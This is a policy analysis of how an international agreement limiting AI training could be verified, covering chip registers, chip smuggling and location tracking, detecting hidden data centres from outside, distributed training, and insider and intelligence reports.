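Sampling a register cannot detect chips that were never on it. If a state owns 2 million H100-equivalents when an agreement starts and declares 1.95 million, the hidden 50,000 are left out of the opening inventory, and every later balance can show nothing missing.

Millions of AI chips are already in use, and Scher and Thiergart know of no central record of them. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia would ship between 1.5 and 2 million H100s in 2024. The half a million chips between those figures could carry out about 60 training runs of 10^26 FLOP in a year. Nvidia's accounts would narrow the range considerably, but they would often list the first buyer rather than the present owner.

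The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would give the parties 120 days to register every cluster of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of capacity, worth about $500,000 in 2025. The parties would then have to give at least 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. The registration cut-off would exempt nearly all private individuals, but an unregistered cluster of 16 H100s could finish a run of 10^22 FLOP, the size at which the draft starts to require approval, in about 18 days.

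South Africa is the best precedent for checking a declaration of this kind. It had secretly built six nuclear bombs and part of a seventh, and had dismantled them by the time its safeguards agreement took effect in September 1991. The following month it gave the IAEA a list of its nuclear material. The list included the uranium from the bombs, but South Africa did not disclose until March 1993 that the uranium had been in bombs.

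To test whether the list was complete, inspectors reconstructed the history of the pilot enrichment plant at Valindaba, which had made the bomb material and closed in 1990. They used its operating records to calculate how much uranium-235 had gone in, then compared this with the amounts in the enriched product, the depleted leftovers and the waste. At first the figures did not balance. After more work on the records and measurements of the leftovers, the agency concluded in 1993 that the figures were consistent, given the usual uncertainty in historical data, and that it had no indication that anything was missing.

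This took nearly two years, although the South African government let inspectors go almost anywhere they asked and the plant's former staff answered their questions. The 120 days in the draft AI agreement would be enough to write a list, but probably not to check one. A government that wanted to keep a reserve of chips would also be much less helpful than South Africa's, which was trying to prove it had given up its weapons.

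Chips should be easier to account for than South Africa's bomb material in one respect. South Africa had made the material itself, so inspectors depended heavily on its records. For chips made abroad, inspectors could compare the state's list with the records of the fab, the memory makers and the designer, most of which the state could not alter. Baker and colleagues think inspectors could establish the location and owner of many existing chips this way, though they call the existing stock a challenge.

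### Smuggling and the attempts to stop it

American export controls are the largest practical test so far of whether anyone can keep track of AI chips. They have stopped open sales of the best chips to China but have not prevented smuggling. On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that he believed smugglers were getting computers with his company's chips into China (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*, 2026).

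*5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached restricted destinations in the three months to July 2025. At roughly $31,000 each, that would be 32,000 H100s, enough to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in three months. Smugglers charge more than the list price, so the true number of chips is probably lower.

Prosecutors have brought several cases. In August 2025 they charged two Chinese nationals living in California with sending chips to China through Singapore and Malaysia over nearly three years. In October 2026 police arrested the owner of a Californian server company, Earthmade Computer, on an indictment alleging that more than $300 million worth of servers had been sent by a similar route with false papers. Some of those servers contained gaming chips, which a register of data centre chips might leave out. Rajaraman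 and colleagues note that in each case investigators worked out what had happened from shipping and payment records months or years afterwards, and a training run could have finished long before then.

In a third case, prosecutors in 2026 charged three men connected with Super Micro, including an executive, with conspiring to smuggle servers to China. According to the indictment, which Avellar and Grunewald describe, the conspirators tried to deceive inspectors by replacing the servers they had shipped with dummies that carried copied labels and serial numbers. One defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check that the equipment works as well as read its labels.

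These are mostly accusations that no court has yet tested. They also concern private smugglers evading the American government. A state hiding its own chips could use its customs service and intelligence agencies.

On 16 November the US Commerce Department announced a licence requirement for overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing to companies with headquarters in China (Faisal 2026, *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*). The limit is 12 million points of processing performance. An H100 scores about 15,800 on the measure that American export rules normally use, so if this rule uses the same measure, the limit would be roughly 760 H100s. That many chips would take just over a year to complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP.

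The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The Semiconductor Industry Association opposed it in March 2026 as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says that staff from Nvidia, one of the association's members, told him privately that the company could track its chips (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). The bill would also accept facility inspections or company statements, so companies might comply mostly through paperwork rather than by tracking chips.

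On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed adding this bill and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). One of the others would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, notes that the measures have a good chance because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. They were not yet law in early December.

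### Checking where a chip is

The most discussed kind of location tracking relies on the speed of light. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and sends back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres a second, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains that replies to several servers narrow the area further. A satellite positioning receiver would be more precise, but an operator can feed it a false signal.

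Networks also add delays of their own, which vary from one message to the next. The checker must accept some slow answers or it would keep accusing honest owners, and a smuggler can use this slack to relay messages from farther away. Rajaraman and colleagues estimate the distance that a smuggler could hide as

hidden distance = speed in fibre × (longest accepted time − fastest honest time) / 2

In a simulation of an ordinary 5G mobile network, the difference between the two times was 39 milliseconds, enough to hide about 3,900 kilometres. The proposed design puts a radio inside the chip's package and uses a faster type of 5G connection, which cut the difference to 2.6 milliseconds, or 260 kilometres. A chip that failed the check would stop working until it passed again. The design has only been simulated, with one chip in an otherwise empty radio cell. It would need new chip packages and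 a private 5G cell at every approved site.

On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software combines reports from the servers with measurements of delay, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The software covers about 100,000 chips, a small share of those in use, and Nvidia has given no start date for the requirement. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that the customer runs the software, so can switch it off.

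Avellar and Grunewald rate delay measurements as highly effective, whereas Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could resist a capable state. The two assessments concern different opponents. A smuggler may not be able to extract the secret key from a chip, but a national laboratory might. It could then use the key to make another machine respond from the approved location.

A more basic problem for an AI agreement is that location checks are imprecise. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology put the accuracy of these checks at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That may be enough to distinguish a chip in Malaysia from one in China, but it would not reveal that a government had moved chips from a declared data centre to a secret one across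 town. A chip in storage or cut off from the internet would not respond to a check, though the lack of response would at least give inspectors a serial number to investigate.

China would also have to trust the tracking system. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, after American politicians called for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. An international body would probably need hardware that both sides had inspected, and this would take time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop secure monitoring features for chips, and another four years before enough chips had them.

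| Measure | State in December 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Export licences and shipping papers | In use | Smugglers forge papers and sell through intermediaries |
| Visits to check exported chips | In use, on a small scale | Hosts can show inspectors dummy servers |
| Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence | In use on about 100,000 chips | The customer controls the software |
| Delay checks that a state could not fake | Early prototypes on H100s, without the necessary security | Poor accuracy, and no answer from chips that are offline |
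| 5G radio inside the chip package | Simulation | Needs new chips and a radio cell at each site |
| Random return of chips | Proposal | Needs a complete register |
| International chip register | Proposal | Depends on an honest opening declaration |

### Chips made in China

Foreign sales records do not cover chips that China makes for itself. Huawei designs the Ascend series, and the Chinese company SMIC can manufacture it. In June 2025 a senior US export official told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, but other estimates were several times higher.

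Public information is not enough to account for AI chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that its database covered only 10 to 20 per cent of China's total AI computing power, as estimated by a market research firm. China stopped submitting machines to the main international ranking of supercomputers in 2022. American export controls may have made Chinese owners even more secretive, particularly those with smuggled chips.

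*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists domestic chip manufacture as one way to evade checks based on customs data, and proposes inspections of chip factories. Without inspections, outsiders could estimate an upper limit on Chinese production from the lithography machines and memory that China has imported. This limit would become less useful as Chinese companies learned to make both. An inspectorate would eventually need people or cameras inside Chinese chip factories to count wafers and check the scrap. China would be unlikely to allow this unless it got the same access to the plants that supply Nvidia.

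## Finding hidden data centres from outside

Chip records may show an inspectorate that 20,000 chips are missing, but somebody then has to find the building they are in. Heat is the most useful clue, because AI chips turn nearly all the electricity they draw into heat, which the operator has to remove day and night or the chips will shut down. A site with 100,000 H100s gives off about 140 megawatts of heat, as much as 50,000 electric kettles.

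### What a large data centre shows

The first visible sign of a data centre is its construction, when builders clear land, lay foundations and put up steel in the open, usually for a year or more. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites photograph most of the world's land every few days. Their images are free, and each pixel covers an area ten metres across. The images are sharp enough to show cleared ground and new roofs, but at this stage the building could still be a warehouse.

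Cooling equipment is the best way to tell the two apart. Some data centres use cooling towers, which evaporate water under large fans. Others use air-cooled chillers, long boxes with many small fans that blow air over refrigerant coils. Both usually stand outdoors, and analysts can recognise them in pictures with a resolution of 30 to 50 centimetres.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) worked out how this clue weakens as sites get smaller. They assume that 10,000 H100s need about 10 megawatts, less than the 14 megawatts implied by the earlier figure of 1,400 watts per chip. A site of that size would have an array of cooling towers beside a building of only about 2,000 square metres. This would be unusual, because only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have even one cooling tower. A site with 1,000 chips would more likely use air-cooled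 chillers, which hospitals, hotels and supermarkets also have. For 100 chips, ordinary air conditioning is enough.

The electricity supply is visible too. A large site needs a substation and usually has rows of backup diesel generators, although in China and the Gulf the substation may be indoors. The power company's records would show a high load that hardly changes between day and night. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads, and the US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 100 kilowatts. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm. A host government can also order power companies not to share their records.

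Infrared cameras could show whether a site is running. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a working data centre may stay within a narrow temperature range all day because its chips run continuously. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* describes a drone flight over a 50-megawatt hall with a reported start date of October 2025. The cooling units were in place but uniformly cold, so the company concluded that the hall was not yet operating. SynMax sells this kind of monitoring. Drones also need permission to fly. SatVu launched an infrared satellite with a resolution of up to 3.5 metres in March 2026, but it is not yet known how small a data centre it could detect.

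High water use can help reveal a data centre, but only at some sites. Removing 100 megawatts of heat by evaporation takes about 3,500 cubic metres of water a day, more than an Olympic swimming pool holds. Meters and permits would record this, but power stations and food factories also use a lot of water, and air-cooled chillers need very little. At 10 megawatts, even an evaporative system uses only about as much water as 300 American homes.

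Fibre-optic cables are the weakest clue. Builders may need permits and trenches to lay them, but the same is true for any office park. During a training run, the heavy data traffic is between chips inside the site, and Koopmanschap and Barten describe the traffic to the outside as modest and intermittent.

| Sign | How outsiders can observe it | What else it could be | Where it fades |
|---|---|---|---|
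| Construction | Satellites, building permits | A warehouse or factory | Small sites, which may fit inside existing buildings |
| Cooling equipment | Detailed satellite or aerial pictures | A hospital, cold store or factory | Below about 10 megawatts |
| Electricity use | Power company records, pictures of substations | A smelter, paper mill or cryptocurrency mine | Hard to single out at 10 megawatts, unremarkable at 1 |
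| Heat | Infrared drones and satellites | Any plant that runs day and night | Unknown |
| Water use | Meters, permits, visible vapour | A power station or food factory | Below about 10 megawatts, or at any size with air cooling |
| Fibre links | Permits, signals intelligence | An office park or telephone exchange | Weak at any size |

### How Epoch AI estimates power from fans

Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, runs the most thorough public effort to measure data centres from outside. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its analysts identify the type of cooling unit in a satellite picture, measure the unit, and count its fans. They compare these features with the makers' specifications for hundreds of products to estimate how much heat each unit can remove. Then they calculate:

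power for computing = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Multiplying the result by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, and by 1.4 for most others, gives the peak power of the whole site.

At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Their model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed the water flow through the towers as 144,480 gallons a minute, which corresponds to a cooling capacity of about 212 megawatts.

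The specifications of cooling equipment suggest that a data centre's true capacity could be between half and twice Epoch's estimate. Where Epoch had another figure for comparison, its model's estimate was between 77 and 118 per cent of that figure. Epoch expects its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true capacity four times out of five. However, it had adjusted the model using some of the same comparisons, so the model may be less accurate for unfamiliar designs. Epoch's analysts once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got an implausible estimate of 1.5 gigawatts for one building. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside, although one building can house tens of thousands of chips.

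Inspectors could still notice a site despite an error of this size, but they would be unsure how soon a training run there could finish. If they estimated a site at 35 megawatts and the true figure was between half and double that, it might hold anywhere from 12,500 to 50,000 H100s. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take nearly eight months on 12,500 H100s and two months on 50,000.

In early December 2026, Epoch AI's database covered 96 sites and an estimated 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, though the true share could be from 30 to 79 per cent. The project began in late 2025 with 13 American sites, described in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, and covered about 15 per cent of capacity. The analysts look for large sites first and acknowledge that they miss many below 100 megawatts. This is a serious omission for an inspectorate, because a 100-megawatt site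 could hold about 70,000 H100s and finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in six weeks.

### Ajman, Memphis and Horinger

Satellite pictures are good for checking what owners say about known sites. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* follows a 100-megawatt project at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates. In October 2024 the developer, Khazna, announced that it had broken ground, and a picture from the day before confirmed this. In April 2025 Khazna said the steel structures were complete, but a picture taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the steelwork still looked incomplete in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but it also moved its target date from the third quarter of 2025 to December 2026, and the new date covers only the first phase.

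The other case is Colossus, a site the company xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee, for about 200,000 chips. Analysts could see three substations. The local utility had published the capacity of two of them, 8 and 150 megawatts, and the third looked about as big as the larger one. The utility later confirmed that it would supply another 150 megawatts. Estimates based on the cooling equipment ranged from 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published figure of 300.

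There was also something close to an enforcement case in Memphis. In the spring of 2025, photographs from a chartered aeroplane showed 35 gas turbines at the site, where xAI had permission for 15, according to the Federation. Residents complained, and the company began removing the extra turbines. A satellite picture from October showed 12. A treaty inspectorate would rarely find detection this easy, because these turbines were large outdoor machines at a well-known address.

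Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a study of Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia, is a better guide to investigating sites in a country that publishes less. It traces the campus from the first land clearing in October 2023. One group of buildings lacked the cooling that AI chips need, so the analysts left it out. To decide whether the others were running, they looked for coloured smears on the cooling fans, which appear when the blades are turning because satellite cameras record different colours at slightly different moments. They also looked for water vapour and parked cars. In March 2026 one building had its cooling towers but no vapour, and a crane still stood over it, so the analysts judged that it was not yet at full capacity.

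By August 2026 three buildings were operating, with an estimated 170 megawatts of computing equipment and computing capacity equivalent to 81,000 H100s. That would be enough to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about five weeks. It is only 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest site in the world, according to a November report listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The capacity estimate depends on which Huawei chips are inside, and these cannot be identified from satellite images.

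Twenty months passed between the clearing of the land and the start of the first building. An inspectorate that noticed the clearing would have had far more warning than the training run itself could give. But xAI built its first Colossus cluster inside an existing factory, reportedly in 122 days.

None of these owners was hiding its site. Khazna issued press releases, the Memphis utility published a map, and Huawei's project began with an official ceremony. The three cases therefore show how well outsiders can watch a known data centre. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite pictures poorly suited to finding one whose location is unknown.

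### Searching without an address

Even a rough location makes a data centre much easier to find. After a newspaper reported that Amazon was building in Mississippi, Epoch's analysts looked through pictures of Madison County, found a large cleared area, and recognised the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana.

Searching a whole country is much harder. Commercial satellite pictures cost from about $15 per square kilometre, so covering all of China once would cost at least $144 million. An inspectorate could reduce the cost by using free pictures to spot new construction and buying detailed ones only for likely places. It would also need software to sort the pictures. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a program by Joshua Clymer that, in its test, recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. They acknowledge that their estimate of the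 size below which satellite detection fails rests largely on this one small test.

False alarms would take up much of the staff's time. Suppose a country has 50,000 large industrial buildings, one of which is a hidden data centre, and the software wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. Analysts would then have to rule out about 500 buildings. Electricity records would shorten the list only partly, because refrigerated warehouses, like data centres, have chillers and draw power steadily.

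Governments can get sharper satellite images than the public can, which would help intelligence agencies identify the equipment outside a building. In 2019 President Trump posted an American spy satellite's picture of an Iranian launch site, and independent analysts estimated its resolution at about ten centimetres. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants intelligence agencies to gather better intelligence on foreign AI development.

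### The dispute over concealment

In June 2026 the developer Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos". The piece supports having the option of a verified pause and explains why one would be difficult. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* had argued almost the opposite about the largest sites, pointing to their conspicuous cooling equipment and the thousands of people who build them. OpenAI's site in Abilene had about 3,000 such workers in July 2025.

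The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is also more optimistic than Anthropic. Its *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) judges that a violator would be "highly unlikely" to keep even a network of many small sites secret. That judgement assumes an agreement already in force, most chips located, protection for informants and a right to inspect suspected sites, none of which exist in the world Anthropic was describing.

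Their claims are also partly about different things. Anthropic's sentence is about training runs, and satellites can't see a run inside a known data centre because the cooling fans run whatever the chips are computing. The comparison with silos works less well for buildings, since a gigawatt data centre is far bigger than a silo, and in 2021 independent researchers used commercial satellite pictures to find more than 200 new missile silos in China's western deserts. But data centres have many innocent uses, unlike silos, which have hardly any.

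| Site | Time for a run of 10^26 FLOP | Prospects of finding it from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 700,000 H100s, 1 gigawatt | 4 days | Very good, probably during construction |
| 100,000 H100s, 140 megawatts | 29 days | Good, though a determined state might succeed in hiding it |
| 25,000 H100s, 35 megawatts | Just under 4 months | Fair if the cooling is visible, but public databases miss many sites this size |
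| 10,000 H100s, 10 to 14 megawatts | Nearly 10 months | Doubtful, and poor if the owner takes care |
| 1,000 H100s, 1 to 1.4 megawatts | 8 years | Very poor without a tip |

Jared Kaplan disclosed on 4 December that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, which suggests that a violator may not need one of the world's largest data centres to get near the frontier. Evidence that gigawatt sites are impossible to hide therefore does not settle whether a 35-megawatt site could be hidden.

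Putting the site underground would hide the building, but air or water would still have to carry its heat to the surface, and the builders would have to put the excavated earth somewhere. Western intelligence services found Iran's underground enrichment plant at Fordow before Iran declared it, and a large hall of AI chips would need far more electricity than that plant did. Scher and Thiergart note that states already use geophysical methods to detect underground construction. Seismic sensors can also pick up vibration from fans and compressors, but they have to be close to the site, so they are better for confirming a suspicion than for searching a country. Baker and colleagues concede that inspectors would struggle to find well-hidden sites with strong security.

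A data centre is harder to detect at an industrial site that already uses a lot of power. A smelter making 200,000 tonnes of aluminium a year draws around 320 megawatts, so a 35-megawatt data hall next door would add only 11 per cent. Inspectors could compare the electricity used with the metal sold, but smelters vary in efficiency by about that much. They would do better to look for rows of chillers, which a smelter has little use for, and to ask who supplied them.

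### Training across many sites

This section has so far assumed that all the chips are in one place. Developers normally prefer this because chips training the same model must constantly exchange corrections, which is easier over short, fast cables. In distributed training, each site keeps its own copy of the model and trains it on a different share of the data. The sites then average their changes, and all continue from the same updated version.

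Newer methods let each site do more work between exchanges. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) cites experiments that matched ordinary training with about 500 times less communication, though they used only 32 H100s in four groups and small models of up to a billion parameters. In November 2024 the company Prime Intellect finished a larger public run, INTELLECT-1, with chips on three continents. It trained a 10-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, which comes to about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, or less than a thousandth of 10^26.

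Large companies have done much larger distributed training runs over their own fast networks. Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several data centres in 2023, but each of those is visible by satellite. Seferis and Fist consider it unknown whether low-communication methods would work for the largest models. In late 2025 Epoch expected single-site training to remain normal for the next two years, because data centres were growing fast enough to allow it. But that forecast is about companies that want to train cheaply and reliably, and a violator might accept a slower, more expensive run to avoid attention.

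Distributed training is harder to detect by its power use and heat because the total stays about the same but is spread across many sites. A search for cooling towers or unusual electricity bills would find nothing if every site looked like an ordinary business. Watching only the largest data centres would also encourage cheats to use smaller ones, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). Researchers regard small unregistered sites as a gap in verification, and most of the remedies they propose do not depend on seeing the sites from outside.

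### Registers, cloud records and people

One remedy is to register chips by memory as well as speed. MIRI's draft agreement required owners to register any cluster faster than 16 H100s. In April 2026 MIRI added that owners must also register a slower cluster if it has more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount on 16 H100s. Training needs memory to hold the model and the intermediate results of each calculation, so speed alone does not determine how useful a cluster is.

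MIRI estimates that the rule change would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model on unregistered hardware and require five times as many separate groups of chips. These figures come from a simulation that extrapolates from published experiments to untested sizes. The change would also cover more owners who aren't training models in secret, and who may have bought the memory to run models for customers.

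Tracking chips from the factory would limit how many a violator could collect. In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Goldstein (2026) says a pause would be unenforceable without control of the chip supply chain. Koopmanschap and Barten add that if every new chip went to a monitored site, inspectors would need to search only for chips that existed when the agreement began. Of 20.2 million such chips, Epoch had traced 15.7 million to the company that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to leave about a million unaccounted for, which roughly limits the size of the largest possible hidden cluster. That limit is still very high, since a million H100s could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in three days.

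A violator might also rent chips, splitting a large order among several accounts or cloud companies so that no single order is big enough to report. Seferis and Fist compare this to splitting bank deposits to avoid money-laundering checks, and propose a similar solution. Cloud companies already record how many chips a customer rents and for how long, and they can measure network traffic and energy use without reading the customer's code. If they also checked identities and reported large jobs to a central body, its staff could add up orders that belonged together.

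The central body would have to distinguish model training from other computing work. Ansari cites software that did this with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs, but the data came from cooperative users. Researchers have not systematically tested the software against customers who disguise their work, and it is less accurate when a job is split among several providers. Seferis and Fist also assume that fewer than ten cloud companies can handle frontier training. That assumption looks less safe now that 25,000 H100s may be enough to do it.

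Another of their assumptions is poorly suited to an agreement to stop training. They would count the system as a success if it forced a violator to take at least three years, because the rest of the field would have moved on by then. If everyone else had stopped, the violator would still end up ahead after three years. Cloud records would also not help against a state using its own chips.

People may be the best source of information on small sites. Each site needs technicians to install and repair its machines, and MIRI doubts that a violator running a large network could be sure that none of them would report it. Splitting a project into smaller sites makes each building less conspicuous but means that more people have been inside one.

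## Insider reports, intelligence and financial records

A technician at a hidden site can help an inspectorate only if the technician can contact it safely and the inspectorate has grounds to believe the report. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, the international body would rely mainly on what the parties' intelligence services chose to share. It would also take reports from individuals, but would have no spies of its own.

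### Employees and contractors

Mordechai Vanunu worked for roughly nine years as a technician at Israel's nuclear centre near Dimona. He smuggled in a camera and took about 60 photographs, which he gave to *The Sunday Times* in London in 1986. They showed an underground plant for separating plutonium and models of bomb parts. From his figures for the plant's output, experts estimated that Israel had 100 to 200 nuclear weapons, far more than most outsiders had thought. American officials had visited Dimona repeatedly in the 1960s without finding the plant.

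Israeli agents lured Vanunu to Rome, drugged him and took him back to Israel, where a court sentenced him to 18 years in prison. The IAEA could not follow up his disclosures because Israel has never joined the NPT. An AI inspectorate would have the same difficulty with a tip about a state outside the agreement.

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, examined well-known whistleblowers, most of them in the United States. At least 90 per cent worked for the organisation they reported, and at least 87 per cent seemed to have partly moral motives. Between 57 and 67 per cent suffered retaliation. At least two-thirds first reported the wrongdoing within a year of discovering it. Even that could be too late to stop a two-month training run, but insiders could also report the chip purchases or building work that came before it. The sample leaves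 out people who kept quiet or whom nobody believed, so it is weak evidence of how often insiders speak up.

Baker and colleagues consider how to reach employees whom a state is watching. Encrypted websites are not enough if the state has tampered with an employee's computer or put a camera above the desk. Employers could instead be required to send relevant staff on regular visits to an office that the inspectors control. If every visit lasted the same amount of time, its length would not reveal who was an informant. Inspectors could also show engineers what their employer had declared about their work and ask whether it was right. An engineer could then expose a false declaration without knowing beforehand that there was a violation. This approach would work best at declared companies, since inspectors would not know whom to invite from a hidden site.

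### How many people can keep a secret

OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3, and Google DeepMind 1,254 to Gemini, according to Baker and colleagues. These lists probably leave out many builders, guards and suppliers. More people would know about a hidden data centre than about secret training at a declared one, where perhaps only the researchers, some officials and the managers of the chips would know.

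Much larger groups have kept secrets for years, at least from the public.

| Project | People involved | How insiders exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, United States | About 125,000 at its peak | Klaus Fuchs and others told the Soviet Union during the war, but the public learned of it only after Hiroshima |
| Codebreaking at Bletchley Park, Britain | About 9,000 at its peak | John Cairncross told the Soviet Union during the war, but the full story became public only in 1974 |
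| Plutonium plant at Dimona, Israel | About 150 with access | Vanunu told a newspaper after about 20 years |
| Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organisation | Tens of thousands | Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain after about 15 years |

AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes how the Manhattan Project separated its working groups, housed scientists' families in government-run accommodation and monitored their communications. Most of the project's workers did not know they were helping to build a bomb. These measures kept the secret from newspapers but not from Soviet intelligence. Other projects have come to light much sooner, such as Natanz, which Iranian exiles revealed before it was finished.

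Dimona gives a very rough idea of the odds. About 150 people worked there for 20 years before one of them went to the press, which is one disclosure in 3,000 person-years. If each insider has a chance *q* of reporting a project in any year, the chance that at least one of *n* insiders reports it within *t* years is

1 − (1 − *q*)^(*nt*)

With *q* at one in 3,000, a covert AI project with 300 insiders would have an 18 per cent chance of exposure in two years. If safe channels and rewards made insiders ten times as likely to talk, the chance would rise to 87 per cent. Even then, a project with 50 insiders that took one year would have only a 15 per cent chance of exposure.

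One case is a weak basis for estimating how often insiders speak out, and AI researchers may be more willing to talk than Dimona's staff were. Scher and colleagues argue that people in a covert project may fear what they are building. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher resigned publicly in September 2026, warning that AI could threaten human existence. However, the researcher did not have to escape from a secret government site to speak out.

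Automation is likely to reduce the number of insiders. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, expects AI systems to do much or perhaps all of the research by the time any agreement takes effect. Baker and colleagues think some people would remain as leaders and maintenance staff. They also suggest that developers could be required to train AI systems that do engineering work to report violations. A violator could remove this behaviour from the systems, but somebody would have to do so and would therefore know about it.

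### Intelligence from other governments

The IAEA's statute asks member states to give the agency any information they think would help it. By 2011 more than ten states had supplied material about Iran's suspected weapons work, totalling over a thousand pages. Agency staff checked whether the technical details, names and dates agreed with one another, and compared the material with Iran's own statements, purchasing records and interviews with people who had supplied the programme. The staff judged the material "overall, credible".

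Iran called the documents forgeries and complained that it could not examine copies of some of them. The governments that supplied these had not allowed the agency to share copies, for fear of exposing their sources. An AI inspectorate would have the same problem, since a state can't properly answer evidence it has not seen.

The IAEA limits access to such material to staff who need it, but this has not prevented every breach. In 2025 it reported conclusive evidence that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential agency documents. A similar theft from an AI inspectorate could lead to an informant's death.

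Iran also complains that relying on a few intelligence services, mainly those of Israel and the United States, lets their governments choose the agency's targets. Russia raised a similar concern when the agency extended its state-level approach in the early 2010s. The complaint has some merit, since American officials had concluded by about 1970 that Israel probably had nuclear weapons, and their government chose not to press the matter. But a tip from a biased source can still be true, as the uranium at Turquzabad showed.

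Baker and colleagues advise against giving an international agency its own spies, because this would expose states to a new kind of espionage. They think countries with weak intelligence services could rely on the United States and China to watch each other. This would work less well if the violator were a close ally of either, because its patron might prefer to overlook the violation. An inspectorate could partly correct for this by buying its own satellite images and choosing some checks at random.

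### Shipping and payment records

A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, copied centrifuge designs while working in the Netherlands in the 1970s. A colleague, Frits Veerman, warned their employer about him and later lost his job. Khan used the designs in Pakistan's bomb programme, then sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya through a network of suppliers.

The owner of the German ship *BBC China* diverted it to Italy in October 2003, acting on American and British intelligence. Officials found containers of centrifuge parts on board that had been made in Malaysia and shipped through Dubai, bound for Libya. Libya gave up its weapons programme that December and opened its records, which showed that it had ordered 10,000 centrifuges and received a bomb design. Malaysian police traced a contract for the parts, worth about $3.4 million, to a factory whose owners said they had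 thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry. The IAEA followed the network through more than 20 countries, and Iran admitted that it had received drawings of a more advanced centrifuge.

The purchasing records were useful because each one led to other customers and suppliers, but they came only after Khan had been selling for well over a decade. The IAEA later set up a unit to analyse nuclear trade. The unit asks companies to report suspicious enquiries even if they turned the buyer down.

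A covert AI project would also leave records of payments. At about $31,000 each, 25,000 H100s would cost $775 million. Wasil and colleagues propose that banks report unusual purchases of AI hardware, as they already report suspected money laundering, and that investigators compare these reports with customs data. In one case they cite, an American bank's report led investigators to an international bribery scheme, and the authorities seized more than $100 million. However, shell companies can disguise the buyer.

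### Job postings, publications and missing researchers

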